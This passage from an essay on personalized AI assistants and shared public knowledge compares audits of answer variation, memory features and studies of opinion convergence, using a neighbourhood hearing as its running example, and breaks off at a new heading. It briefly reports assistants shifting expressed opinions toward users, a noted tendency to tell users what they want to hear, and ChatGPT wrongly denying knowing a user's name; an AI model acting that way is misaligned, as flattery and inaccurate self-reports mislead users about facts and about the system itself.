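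Exclusion of this kind is older than broadcasting. Print helped speakers of very different kinds of French or English understand each other on paper, and in Anderson's account this is how they came to see themselves as one people. But printers couldn't make money from every dialect, so a few dialects close to the printed form gained standing and the others lost it. The German of the north-west became Platt Deutsch, a mostly spoken dialect that others looked down on, and its speakers could join the new common ground only by using another form of German.

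People whose views the papers left out knew what everyone else was reading, but couldn't tell from it who else shared their views. A reader who privately rejected a prevailing norm and never saw her view in print had good reason to think that hardly anyone agreed with her. A medium that reaches everybody can therefore sustain pluralistic ignorance as well as end it, depending on what its editors publish.

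### Audiences had split up before AI assistants arrived

The audience whose loss Katz regretted had been shrinking for years. According to Mihm, the number of national cable networks in the United States grew from 82 to 174 in the six years to 1998. Chwe cites a 1998 comparison in which *Seinfeld*, one of the biggest hits of the 1990s, drew a third of the audience share that *The Beverly Hillbillies* had drawn in the 1960s. When cable reached Israel, *Zapping in the Holy Land* compared households that had cable with similar households still waiting for it, and found that those with cable had changed what they watched, how much they watched and how often they switched channels.

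Local news also declined as newspapers closed. Zuckerman (2026) reports in *Civic Information Architecture* that more than 400 American daily newspapers closed between 2005 and 2023, leaving just over a thousand. He cites a 2019 Duke University study which found that newspapers produced nearly 60% of local news stories, although most Americans got their news from broadcasts and social media. The paper that would have announced the hearing to Ana's street may have closed long before any of the neighbours had an AI assistant.

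The most recent broad figures come from the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), a survey of about 97,500 people in 48 countries and territories. For the first time, social media and video networks are the most widely used source of news, at 54%, ahead of television at 52% and news organizations' own websites and apps at 51%. They lead mostly because the other two have declined since 2020, television by 13 percentage points and news sites by 12. The share of people who get news only from social media and video networks has doubled over the same period, to 12%.

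Common ground shrinks faster than these audience figures, because it takes at least two people. If 65% of people watch television news and their habits are unrelated, the chance that two of them both watch it is 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42%. If the share of viewers falls to 52%, that chance falls to about 27%. Television lost a fifth of its viewers, but the share of pairs who both watch fell by more than a third. Neighbours and relatives have similar habits, so their chances of both watching are higher, but those chances would fall in much the same way.

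People also get the news at less regular hours than the readers Anderson described. The Reuters Institute found that few people of any age have fixed routines for when, where and how often they follow it. Among people aged 18 to 24 who hadn't read a newspaper in the past week, 56% had never read one regularly.

This does not mean that people have retreated into separate worlds. In 2012, the media researchers James Webster and Thomas Ksiazek examined American data on 236 television and internet outlets and found that their audiences overlapped a great deal, with little sign of separate groups loyal to their own outlets. The Twitter experiment, a few years later, found that Democrats and Republicans responded similarly to the same articles.

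Audience overlap between outlets can conceal differences in what people see. Readers of the same printed newspaper get the same front page, but two people who get their news on Facebook, as 43% of respondents in the Reuters Institute's survey do, are counted in the same audience even if they have never seen the same story.

A fair comparison has to set AI assistants against these feeds as well as Walter Cronkite's broadcasts. The table lists what each medium normally provides.

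| | Same content | Same time | Sign that others have it | Record open to all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed daily newspaper | Yes | Within a day | Copies in other people's hands | Back issues |
| Network news in the 1960s | Yes, and similar on rival channels | Yes | Few channels to choose from | Very little |
| Personalized social media feed | Each post is the same, but the selection differs | Rarely | Counts of views and likes, and comments | Public posts, while they stay up |
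| Private answer from an AI assistant | The user can't tell | No | None | None, unless the user shares it |

Someone who replaces the evening news with an AI assistant loses most of what the first three columns describe. People who use a personalized feed have already lost the common selection and the common hour. If they switch to an assistant, they also lose the view counts and comments that showed them other people had seen a post, and they can no longer send a neighbour to the same post. We don't know how common either switch will be, since only 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's survey use AI assistants for news in a given week.

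## How much do accurate AI answers differ from one person to the next?

According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people use an AI assistant for news in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% call an assistant their main source. Weekly use is most common in the youngest age group (17%, compared with 5% in the oldest) and among people who already follow the news closely. Most users therefore still get news elsewhere, and lose less common ground than they would if they relied on an assistant alone.

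People also ask AI about public matters other than news. In a six-country survey for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 24% used AI to look for information in a given week, but only 6% used it for news. Looking for information covers private matters such as recipes as well as public ones such as street closures. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, cites a September 2026 survey in which 11% of registered American voters said they used AI chatbots for election information.

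Many people also get AI answers without choosing to. For many searches, Google puts a written summary, the AI Overview, above its ordinary results. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that in December 2025 these summaries appeared for 51.5% of a large sample of real users' queries. They appeared for 93.8% of queries about what particular American politicians were known for, but only 8.1% of queries about topics trending at the time, so they are more common for background to the news than for the news itself.

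### From question to answer

An assistant goes through several steps to produce an answer, and two people's answers can diverge at any of them.

1. The app puts together the text that the model will read. Besides the question, this can include earlier turns of the conversation, standing instructions that the user has written, notes saved from past conversations (the assistant's *memory*) and data from connected apps. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, point out that Google's Gemini can draw on a user's web searches, and Meta's assistant on what the user does on Facebook and Instagram.
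2. If the model searches the web, it writes its own search queries, which can change even when the question doesn't. *Ask Again* (2026) reports on 400 sets of repeated questions. ChatGPT kept to a single search query in only two of the sets, while Perplexity, an AI search engine, did so in 298.
3. The search returns pages. Which ones it returns depends on the date, on the user's location and device, and on which publishers let the AI company use their work. Grossman and colleagues list 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and the New York Times, that turned up in Google's ordinary results and AI Overviews but never in Gemini's answers. All of them block the crawler that Google uses for Gemini.
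4. The model writes the answer piece by piece, choosing each piece partly by chance. The same model can therefore answer the same question differently, and another version of it may have different habits about what to include.

Two personalized answers can both be accurate and still differ in which facts they include, which they emphasize, how much detail they give and how they frame the same fact. The table shows how this could happen with answers about the street that the council wants to close to through traffic.

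| What differs | What might happen | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the question | Ana asks what the plan means for shops, and Ben what it means for children | Selection |
| Earlier turns | Carla has just asked about her car, so her answer about the plan starts with parking | Emphasis |
| Saved memory | Ben's assistant has a note about his son's asthma and brings up exhaust fumes unasked | Selection |
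| Custom instructions | Ana has told her assistant to keep every answer to three sentences | Depth |
| Connected apps | Carla's assistant can read her calendar and warns her first that the hearing clashes with a class | Emphasis |
| Location and language | A neighbour asks in Turkish, and the search finds a page about the city's traffic policy but not the council's notice | Selection |
| Sources retrieved | One answer follows the council's notice and calls the plan a traffic scheme, while another follows a residents' page and calls it a safer street | Framing |
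| Model version | Ana's model reads the full plan, and Ben's older one reads only the summary | Depth |
| Random sampling | Ana asks again, and the second answer leaves out the bus diversion | Selection |

### Five facts out of twelve

Suppose there are 12 facts worth knowing about the plan, and Ana, Ben and Carla each get an accurate answer containing five of them. If they had all instead read the same bulletin containing five facts, they would have all five in common.

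Now suppose that each answer picks its five facts at random, independently of the others. Each fact has a 5/12 chance of being in Ana's answer and the same chance of being in Ben's, so the chance that both get it is 25/144. With 12 facts, Ana and Ben share an average of 12 × 25/144, or about 2.1. All three neighbours share an average of 12 × (5/12)³, or about 0.9. About 34% of the time, no fact appears in all three answers.

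Together, though, the three of them would know an average of 9.6 of the 12 facts, compared with five from the bulletin. The street as a whole would be better informed, but its residents would have fewer facts in common. Longer answers would overlap more. If each answer contained nine facts, any two neighbours would share 6.75 on average, and all three would share about 5.1.

Real assistants tend to pick the most prominent facts rather than choosing at random, which makes answers more alike. If every answer includes the same three facts, such as the date of the hearing, and only the other two are picked at random from the remaining nine, two neighbours share 3.4 facts on average and all three share 3.1. There is some evidence of a similar concentration in the sources assistants use. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot,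 Gemini and Perplexity. The citations had a Gini index of 0.68, on a scale where 0 means every website gets the same number of citations and 1 means a single website gets them all.

Tailoring can have the opposite effect. If Ana's assistant gives her five facts about deliveries and Ben's gives him five about air quality, the two answers may have no facts in common, which is less overlap than random selection would produce on average. The overlap between two five-fact answers could be anywhere from zero to five facts, depending on which tendency is stronger, so it has to be measured.

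### The same question, asked twice

The simplest test is to ask the same question twice and compare the results. Grossman and colleagues did this with 100 questions, and repeated it with a different city and a different type of device. The table shows what percentage of all the sources in the two lists appear in both. For example, two lists of ten sources would score 67% if they shared eight and 43% if they shared six.

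| | AI Overviews | Gemini | Ordinary Google results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same city and device | 66% | 46% | 78% |
| Different city | 64% | Not tested | 76% |
| Different device | 55% | Not tested | 69% |
| Both different | 55% | Not tested | 67% |

Ordinary search results also vary, so people who searched the web never saw quite the same page. The AI answers vary more, even when nothing about the user has changed. Moving from Newark to Austin added hardly any variation, but switching between a phone and a desktop computer added a noticeable amount.

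Trivial changes of wording also reduced agreement. The researchers swapped "what is" for "what's", abbreviated a name, or added or removed a question mark. Compared with repeating the same question, this lowered the agreement between AI Overviews by 29% on a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list. The drop was 14% for ordinary search and only 4% for Gemini, whose lists already differed so much from one run to the next that there was less agreement to lose.

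Other audits find even less overlap. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) compared the websites that an assistant cited when asked the same thing repeatedly, and found that about 30% were the same for Gemini, 40% for SearchGPT and 50% for Perplexity. The differences grow over time. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) repeated the same queries two months apart and found that the two sets of AI Overviews shared only 18% of their pages, compared with 45% for ordinary search. People ask assistants the same question at different times, so their answers can differ for this reason too.

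The choice of product makes a bigger difference than the device or the wording. AI Overviews and Gemini both come from Google, but they had only 11% of their sources in common for the same question. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) found something similar across companies in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. For two weeks in February 2026, they asked six chatbots 2,100 questions in six languages about that day's BBC reports. The four best systems answered more than 90% correctly, although the questions were multiple choice and scores fell when the researchers removed the options. But each chatbot relied on a noticeably different set of sources for the same events.

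Language also mattered. When asked in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English-language pages reported different details from the Hindi originals. These differences counted as failures in this test because the questions were about details in the BBC's Hindi articles. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. But even if every detail had been true, someone in Kanpur who asked a chatbot about a local car crash could have come away with different facts from a neighbour who read about it in a Hindi newspaper.

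### Different sources, same facts?

These audits mostly count sources, and two sources can report the same fact. If one answer cites the council's notice and another cites the local paper's article about it, both will probably give the same date for the hearing. So the low percentages probably make the answers look more different than they are.

It is hard to say how much they exaggerate, because the evidence is mixed. *Ask Again* compared answers in the form of lists and scored their agreement from 0 to 1. When ChatGPT used the same search query for two lists, they scored 0.82 if they cited the same websites and 0.77 if they cited different ones. So the sources could change with little effect on the recommendations.

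*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) audited Reddit Answers, which summarizes posts from the discussion site Reddit. Two runs of a question about smaller communities produced nearly identical text 74.8% of the time when they retrieved the same sources, but only 0.01% of the time when they retrieved different ones. Grossman and colleagues also found that the more two answers differed in sources, the more they differed in wording, with correlations of 0.62 for AI Overviews and 0.55 for Gemini.

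The two results may be compatible. ChatGPT has often learned the standard answer to a question in training, so it can give that answer whichever pages it finds, while Reddit Answers has to work from the posts. A question about a street closure is more like the Reddit Answers case, because the model can't have learned about the plan before the council announced it. Even so, requiring nearly identical text is a much stricter test than requiring agreement on the facts. To apply the 12-fact example to real answers, researchers would have to list the relevant facts and count how many each pair of answers shares, which none of these audits did.

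### What the assistant knows about the user

The audits so far used questions without a personal history behind them, but most people's assistants have one. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) studied 80 regular ChatGPT users who obtained their data from OpenAI under European privacy law and donated it. The users had the GPT-4o model, according to the Columbia Journalism Review article *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026). The researchers found 2,050 saved memories, belonging to 65 of the users. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without any request that the researchers could detect. They searched users' messages for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed requests phrased in other ways, but probably not enough to change the overall finding.

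In the study, 52% of the memories ChatGPT stored contained psychological information about the user, and 84% were based directly on what the user had said. The memories were therefore mostly accurate, and they give an assistant plenty of information for choosing which facts to mention first. The study doesn't show how often ChatGPT uses them.

To measure these differences, researchers have to look at the answers real people get on their own accounts. For *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues recruited 800 Americans in April and May 2025, half of them ChatGPT users and half Gemini users, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The participants turned personalization on, asked their own chatbots the same 13 questions and sent back the answers.

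Some of the answers were very similar. When asked to recommend five cuisines, ChatGPT included both Italian and Mexican for 378 of the 387 users who got a usable answer, and Ethiopian for only four. Any two of those 378 people shared at least two of their five recommendations, so their answers were at least as similar as the random facts in the street example. Differences by race and gender were mostly too small to distinguish from chance, apart from some obvious ones, such as haircuts for men and women.

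Wang and colleagues also compared these answers with those from a common shortcut, telling the model who the user is supposed to be. When they added a line asking GPT to keep in mind that the user was Black, it recommended the film *Black Panther* every time, compared with 6% of the time for White users. Only one of the 400 real ChatGPT users, half of whom were Black, got that recommendation. Experiments with invented users can therefore greatly exaggerate how much assistants tailor their answers.

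The study is limited because it asked about things like films and restaurants rather than public affairs, and because its ChatGPT users were on a small model that is now old. It also measured personalization by how many of a user's recommendations fell outside the five most common ones, which can't separate tailoring from the random variation that the audits found. The researchers' conclusion that chatbots generally personalize more than users want may therefore partly reflect chance.

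Jain and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, for an average of 90 queries each. They then asked two models to explain one policy that the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as healthcare or immigration. For each topic, one of the models answered twice, once with the student's conversation history and once without it. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own political views. Because the government could adopt many different policies on each topic, the two explanations could differ a great deal and both be accurate.

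On average, the conversation history made no significant difference. But when students judged that the model had inferred their politics very accurately, the explanations came a quarter to half a point closer to their views, on a four-point scale, than when the model had inferred nothing. Students gave the two explanations different ratings 48% of the time, but they never compared two explanations that both lacked the history, so some of those differences may have come from random sampling. The researchers couldn't test the memory features of commercial assistants on this task because companies don't make them available for such experiments.

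### A test with election news

In April 2026, CJR wrote that no study had directly tested how personalization affects the presentation of news and the choice of news sources. Hagar ran such a test that October, with six recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic and five questions about the US midterm elections. He kept the search results the same, so that only the memory could make a difference:

1. Each question came with ten fixed search results. Three were from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist ones and three from right-leaning ones. The tenth made a false claim, for a separate test of misinformation.
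2. The model received either no memory or one sentence about the user, for example that the user liked a certain publisher, was a Republican, worked as a college professor or kept a houseplant on the desk.
3. Every combination of model, memory and question ran ten times, which made 3,000 answers in all. Hagar compared each answer that had a memory with one that had none but the same question and the same order of results.

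A sentence saying that the user liked to read a certain publisher had the largest effect, making that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited. Two of the OpenAI models went from citing the right-leaning publisher in 24% of answers to citing it in 78%. The note that the user was a Republican had a smaller effect, equivalent to swapping one left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in about a fifth of answers. The notes about a professor and a houseplant made no significant difference, so the models responded to what the memory said about politics or reading habits without inferring politics from the user's profession.

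The models also differed in how many sources they cited, which affects overlap just as answer length does in the street example. Without memory, the Anthropic models cited about seven of the ten sources per answer and the OpenAI models cited about three. If the choice were random, two answers that each cite three sources would share 0.9 of them on average, while two that each cite seven would share 4.9. A reader whose answer cites few sources is therefore more likely to miss what another reader saw, regardless of what the assistant has stored about either of them.

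Hagar's percentages probably don't apply to the apps people use. He ran the models in his own research software, and a single sentence placed right before the question stands out more than one note among dozens. The *Black Panther* result is a reason for caution about this kind of set-up, although liking a newspaper is directly relevant to which newspaper to cite. But memory could matter more in practice than in his test, where the search results were fixed, because an assistant that knows its user's tastes might also search for different things. He also counted citations, so two answers with different newspapers at the top could still have reported the same facts.

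### What users can tell about their own answers

The evidence so far suggests that answers vary more with chance and the choice of product than with who is asking, at least when the assistant knows nothing about the person that bears directly on the question. The cause of the variation affects what the neighbours can guess about each other's answers. If Ana knows that Ben's son has asthma and that assistants tailor their answers, she can guess that Ben has heard about the exhaust fumes, but she can't guess which facts were left out of his answer by chance.

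To make even the first guess, Ana has to know that assistants tailor their answers, and many users don't. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 68% of the ChatGPT users had not known that the memory feature existed, nor had 55% of those whose accounts already contained memories. Users can't reliably find out by asking the assistant. When they had entered their name in ChatGPT's settings and then asked whether it knew their name, it answered no 39% of the time. So Ana may not know whether her answer about the street was standard or tailored to a shopkeeper, which she needs to know to judge how much of it Ben is likely to have heard.

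## Do AI assistants bring people's beliefs together or pull them apart?

People's beliefs need not drift apart even though their assistants give them different answers. Ana and Ben may hear more of the same facts from their assistants than they would have found on their own. Some writers on AI and public life think each user will end up with a private version of events, while others think that a few similar systems will lead people back towards the same view of the world.

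### The fear of separation

In *Your Own Private Truman Show*, Bergstrom and West compare the user of a personalized assistant to the hero of the 1998 film *The Truman Show*, who doesn't know that he has spent his whole life on a television set. They expect technology companies to offer everyone a personal "information concierge" that finds material to suit their interests, beliefs and values, and rewrites it for them alone. Social media put people into competing filter bubbles that each held many people, whereas a concierge would give everyone a bubble to themselves. Bergstrom and West think a society like this could not make good decisions together.

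Part of their concern is falsehood and flattery, such as conspiracy theories made to order. If every answer is accurate, their remaining concern is selection. Each reader would get true articles about the local community, but different ones from their neighbours.

A guest essay in VentureBeat calls this "epistemic drift". It concedes that two users who ask the same question today might get similar answers that differ mostly by chance, but its concern is systems that adapt to each user over the years. Bergstrom and West also acknowledge that personalized AI may never catch on, so both pieces are forecasts. The essay on the end of common culture that RealClearBooks excerpted looks back to the years when television gave people the same references.

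*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes two opposing risks. Common knowledge may erode if each system is fitted to its own user, but a model trained on everyone's pooled preferences may make opinions too uniform. The paper cites research in which prolonged use of a model led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. This shows a change in what people wrote, but their beliefs may have stayed the same.

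### The case for convergence

*Convergence* means that people's beliefs become more alike, whether or not they know it. In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews divides communication technologies into those that cause convergence and those that cause divergence. The printing press made beliefs diverge, partly because readers could compare contradictory texts. Network television made beliefs converge, and in the mid-1960s, 90% of the American televisions in use at the dinner hour were showing one of three network newscasts.

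Matthews counts AI models among the technologies that cause convergence, because companies train them on much the same text and because, until a user gives them some context, they "behave basically the same way for everyone". His main example is a quarrel on X over a video of a fatal shooting by an immigration agent. Users asked Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, whether the driver had tried to run the agent over. Grok answered that she hadn't, to the annoyance of many of Musk's followers, and Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers. (Grok's replies appeared in a public thread, so other people could see them, which is not true of most answers from assistants.)

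In an essay that Asia Times republished, the economics blogger Noah Smith argues that a Democrat who talks politics mostly with other Democrats hears the average view of her circle, while an AI model gives her something closer to the average view of the country. Hanania (2026) argues that people pay for AI because they want an accurate account of the world, which leaves little room in the market for a partisan model. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, adds that developers build their models primarily for lawyers, bankers and consultants, who can't use a model that gets facts wrong.

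The philosopher Dan Williams expects AI to pull people towards expert opinion. Matthews quotes his line that social media "democratised information" and language models "technocratise it". According to the news site Hvylya, Williams thinks social media helped populists mainly by exposing voters to views from outside the elite, and less, if at all, through fake news. Eric Levitz makes a similar case in a Vox article, which also circulates as Mewayz's *AI could reverse social medias worst consequence*.

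Smith and Williams make slightly different predictions. The average American and the average expert disagree about many subjects, and on those a model can't pull people towards both views. Either pull would still make beliefs more alike if it were the same for everyone. Smith notes that getting people to agree is different from getting them to believe the truth.

One of the studies Smith cites in support of AI fact-checking also shows that assistants don't always pull people toward the same beliefs. Renault and colleagues collected about 1.67 million requests to Grok and Perplexity on X. When both systems rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and 13.6% of the time one rated a claim true and the other false. At least one of two opposite verdicts must be wrong, so we can learn little from these cases about accurate answers, but they do count against the idea that similar training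 guarantees similar output.

### Burn-Murdoch's simulated users

In the Financial Times analysis *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (28 March 2026), John Burn-Murdoch contrasts media that let more people publish, such as the printing press and TikTok, with radio and television, which favoured elites and experts (quoted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?*, 2026). He thinks AI belongs with radio and television.

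To test this, Hvylya took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans' political views, and had each chatbot discuss every topic several times with users simulated by language models. Half of these users had no political background, and the other half had personas based on the beliefs of real Americans. He assigned the simulated users to chatbots using YouGov data on which chatbots each party's supporters prefer.

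Grok moved users towards the centre-right, so most people shifted right, while hardline conservatives shifted towards the middle. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek moved users towards the centre-left by similar amounts, so most people shifted slightly left, while those on the far left moved back towards the centre. When the chatbots knew a user's politics, talking to them still moved hardliners on both sides away from extreme positions on average.

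In UnHerd (2026), the organizational scientist James Rosen-Birch criticizes how Burn-Murdoch calculated these movements. Rosen-Birch says Burn-Murdoch averaged each simulated user's first position with the chatbot's response, giving the user a weight of 80% and the chatbot 20%. The study cited to support those weights tested models instructed to persuade people, and it didn't find that users in general move 20% of the way towards a model.

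If that is how the calculation worked, it guarantees some convergence whenever a chatbot gives everyone the same answer. For example, if two users start at −5 and +5 on a left-to-right scale and the chatbot answers 0 to both, they move to −4 and +4, and the gap shrinks from 10 to 8. It would also shrink to 8 if the chatbot answered −3 to both, or +7 to both. The analysis can therefore show where the chatbots' answers lie and whether they shift to suit the user, but not that chatbots change people's minds. The test with known politics is informative because a chatbot that repeated each user's own position would have left the gap at 10.

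Differences between products could push some people apart. Suppose Grok's answer is at +2 and GPT's at −2. A mild conservative at +1 uses Grok, and a mild liberal at −1 uses GPT. The same formula takes them to +1.2 and −1.2, so the gap grows from 2 to 2.4. Hardliners at +5 and −5 who use Grok and GPT respectively move closer together, to +4.4 and −4.4. These positions are invented, but they show that some people can become less extreme while others move further apart.

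Rosen-Birch also objects that the analysis ignores models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. That isn't quite fair, because the test in which the chatbot was told the user's politics addresses it. But describing a persona to a chatbot is a much weaker test than months of conversation with a real person.

### What happens to real people

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) compared AI conversations with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts. They took 65 policy proposals from four earlier polls and recruited 4,088 Americans online. Each participant rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talked with one of six models, and then rated the proposals again. About three quarters discussed the topic with the model, for ten minutes on average. The rest, a control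 group, talked with it about travel.

The conversations changed people's ratings by an average of 0.94 points on American political questions and 1.30 points on questions about AI chatbots. The six models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4, had very similar effects. Average opinion also tended to shift in the same direction as it had in the deliberative polls. The participants' views did not become more alike, although these results all fit the argument for convergence.

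| Change from before to after | AI conversations | Deliberative polls |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of views (standard deviation) | +0.10 to +0.11 | −0.13 |
| Gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican | +0.03 | −0.31 |

The small increase in spread was not significantly different from the change in the control group, and the change in the partisan gap could easily be due to chance, so the AI conversations had no clear effect on either. Average opinion could still shift, because if everyone's rating rises by half a point, people are as far apart as before. The deliberative polls did reduce the partisan gap, but their participants had more time, had better materials and heard one another, and the comparison can't separate these causes.

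A single ten-minute conversation can't show what years of use would do. Matthews's claim is partly about people turning to assistants instead of social media, and this experiment didn't ask anyone to give up social media. The conversations may also have been more alike than usual, because participants started with a ready-made message, which they could edit.

A model can also move towards the user. In the personalized conversations studied in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), the average gap between the person's opinion and the model's fell from 3.5 points to 1.6, mostly because the model shifted. People also moved slightly more than they did with a standard model. If Ana and Ben start on opposite sides, each could move closer to an assistant but hardly any closer to each other. The facts in both conversations could still be accurate, because the model shifts the opinion it expresses about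 them.

Personalization can also bring factual beliefs together. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), participants rated whether statements were true. Those who got personalized replies from an AI bot moved their ratings 0.35 points towards the correct answer on average, compared with 0.1 points in the control group. When people on both sides of a question move towards the correct answer, they usually move towards each other too. It therefore matters whether an assistant tailors its explanation of a fact or its choice of facts. Ana and Ben both learn the same fact if it is explained to her in terms of deliveries and to him in terms of his son's asthma, but if the assistant gives them different facts, they have less in common afterwards.

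Any effect may be small in either direction. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep reading little political news however widely they use AI, and that lasting, large-scale changes of opinion will remain hard to bring about.

### Similar beliefs and known beliefs

The experiments described so far measured people's own beliefs. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) also measured second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what other people believe. The study asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to state a view on an issue of their choice and estimate how much each party's supporters would agree with it. The participants then had a short conversation with a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them.

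When the chatbot posed as a member of the other party who agreed with them, participants afterwards saw a smaller divide between the parties on that issue than participants whose chatbot posed as an agreeing member of their own party. The difference was about a fifth of the average divide perceived before the experiment. Participants' own positions did not detectably change. At least four weeks later, the difference in perceived divide was no longer detectable.

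The experiment shows that people's beliefs about others can change, even on little evidence, while their own beliefs stay the same. The researchers assigned the chatbot's party and stance at random, so its stance gave participants no information about what real Democrats or Republicans think.

The reverse can happen too, and it is the more likely result of accurate private answers. People's own beliefs may converge while they go on thinking about others what they thought before. So the content of the answers has to be kept apart from what people can tell about other people's answers, which gives four cases:

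| | People can tell what the others were told | People can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Same content | The clerk reads out five facts at the street meeting | Every neighbour's assistant privately gives the same five facts |
| Different content | A traders' newsletter covers deliveries and a school newsletter covers air quality, and the whole street knows what each one covers | Ana's assistant covers deliveries, Ben's covers air quality, and neither knows what the other was told |

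After the street meeting, the five facts are common knowledge. The two newsletters leave the neighbours with different facts, but Ana knows roughly what Ben has read, so she can ask him about air quality and knows she will have to explain the loading bay to him. Identical private answers give the neighbours shared knowledge of all five facts but common knowledge of none, and different private answers may not even give them shared knowledge. In 2021, Milano and co-authors used the name *epistemic fragmentation* for the condition in the right-hand column, in which no one can see what information others were given.

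Matthews disagrees with Bergstrom and West mostly about the rows of this table. If Matthews is right, people will be in the upper row, but they could still be in the right-hand column. This is easy to miss in his comparison with network television, because television gave viewers similar content and also let them assume that others were watching. A private assistant can give people similar content without letting them assume that others are getting it too.

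Convergence in private can even create pluralistic ignorance. Suppose that 35 of the 100 parents at the school favour keeping smartphones from their children until age 14, and each parent guesses that about 30 do. Many of them then ask their assistants about the evidence and are persuaded, which raises the number in favour to 80. Nobody has seen anyone else change their mind, so each parent still guesses 30. The parents now agree far more than before, but their guesses about one another are much less accurate. Those who will act only if enough others do are therefore no more likely to act.

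### Could each person work out what the others were told?

Someone who thinks assistants bring beliefs together can reply that people can infer what others were told without seeing their screens. If Ana knows that nearly everyone on the street asks an assistant about such plans, and that assistants tell everyone much the same thing, then her own answer is good evidence of what Ben was told. Ben can reason the same way about her, and each can expect the other to do so.

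The theory allows for this. The clerk's two unreliable letters got Ana and Ben to the hearing because both knew that the clerk wrote to both of them. If neighbours know that they all tend to ask similar assistants, that could get them there too. Suppose that each neighbour has an 80% chance of asking about the plan, independently of the others, and that 90% of the answers mention the hearing. For a neighbour who hears about it, the chance that any other neighbour has also heard is then 72%. That is just above the two thirds that Ana and Ben each need, so both can follow the rule of going if their assistant mentions the hearing. If only 80% of the answers mention it, the chance drops to 64%, and both do better by staying at home.

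This works only if people ask similar questions, assistants tailor their answers little, and everyone knows roughly how much the others use the assistants.

There is some good evidence on the effect of asking different questions. University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes a study that found chatbots offer a much narrower range of information than a basic web search. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots want to be your Google replacement* reports that the researchers tested 27 models on 155 topics, using 200 versions of the prompt for each topic, drawn from real users' questions. The models gave 1.7 million answers containing about 70 million claims. Every model's answers were more uniform than the Google results. GPT-5 had the most varied answers of any model, but they were still at least 18.7% less varied than Google's results.

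This suggests that people can word a question differently and still get much the same facts. Because the study looked at claims, it also suggests that audits of cited sources exaggerate how much answers differ. The researchers regard the uniformity as a danger. But models have had a great deal of material to learn from on the study's topics, which included nuclear weapons, marriage and K-pop. They probably have much less on a new street plan, and people may not think to ask about it. The clerk's letter reaches Ben whether or not he is interested, while his assistant is unlikely to mention the hearing unless he asks about something related.

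The requirement that assistants tailor their answers very little is met fairly well when an assistant knows nothing about the user that bears on the question, as the earlier experiments on memory found. It is met less well for politics. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), which focused on personalization that carries over from one conversation to the next, found that ChatGPT tailored its responses to the political views it had inferred about a user.

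Even if tailoring is rare, Ana can assume that others got the same answer only if she believes it is rare. The companies that make assistants give her reasons to think otherwise. CJR reports that OpenAI promises ChatGPT becomes more useful the more people use it, and that Google tells people Gemini "understands you". A user who takes this advertising seriously will doubt that her neighbour got the same answer, even when he did.

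Common ground is currently weakest where it depends on knowing other people's habits. In a June 2026 Pew survey that Kotran cites, 42% of American adults used chatbots to search for information. Even if all of them had asked about the street plan and every answer had mentioned the hearing, someone who knew only this figure would think it just 42% likely that a given neighbour had heard about it, far short of two thirds. The real share would be much lower, since most people who use a chatbot to look things up will never ask about a particular street. Ana might know Ben well enough to know that he asks his assistant about everything, but she can't know a whole city that well.

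The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks chatbots could become the default place to look up facts within a decade, although he doesn't regard this as inevitable (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Arvind Narayanan says chatbots could become a 'truth oracle'*). He expects nearly all straightforward factual questions, such as who is running for office, to go to chatbots, and he compares the growth of trust in them to the way people came to trust Wikipedia. If he is right, people could reasonably assume that anyone can get the same plain facts in a few seconds. That would be enough to settle many arguments, but not to help Ana on Thursday, because she needs to know whether Ben has asked.

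## Can conversation make up for the lack of a shared source?

Ana needs to know whether Ben has heard about the hearing, and she could ask him. If he tells her that he has heard and means to go, they both have the date from a conversation that each knows the other took part in, which is a shared basis in Clark's sense. A minute of talk does more for them than the clerk's unreliable letters did. Someone who isn't worried about private answers could even call the differences between them an advantage, because three neighbours with different answers together know more than three who read the same bulletin, provided they tell each other what they have learned.

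Psychologists have tested whether conversation can make up for the lack of a shared source by giving group members different true facts and letting them talk. The groups often spend their time discussing what everyone already knew.

### Eleven facts on one street

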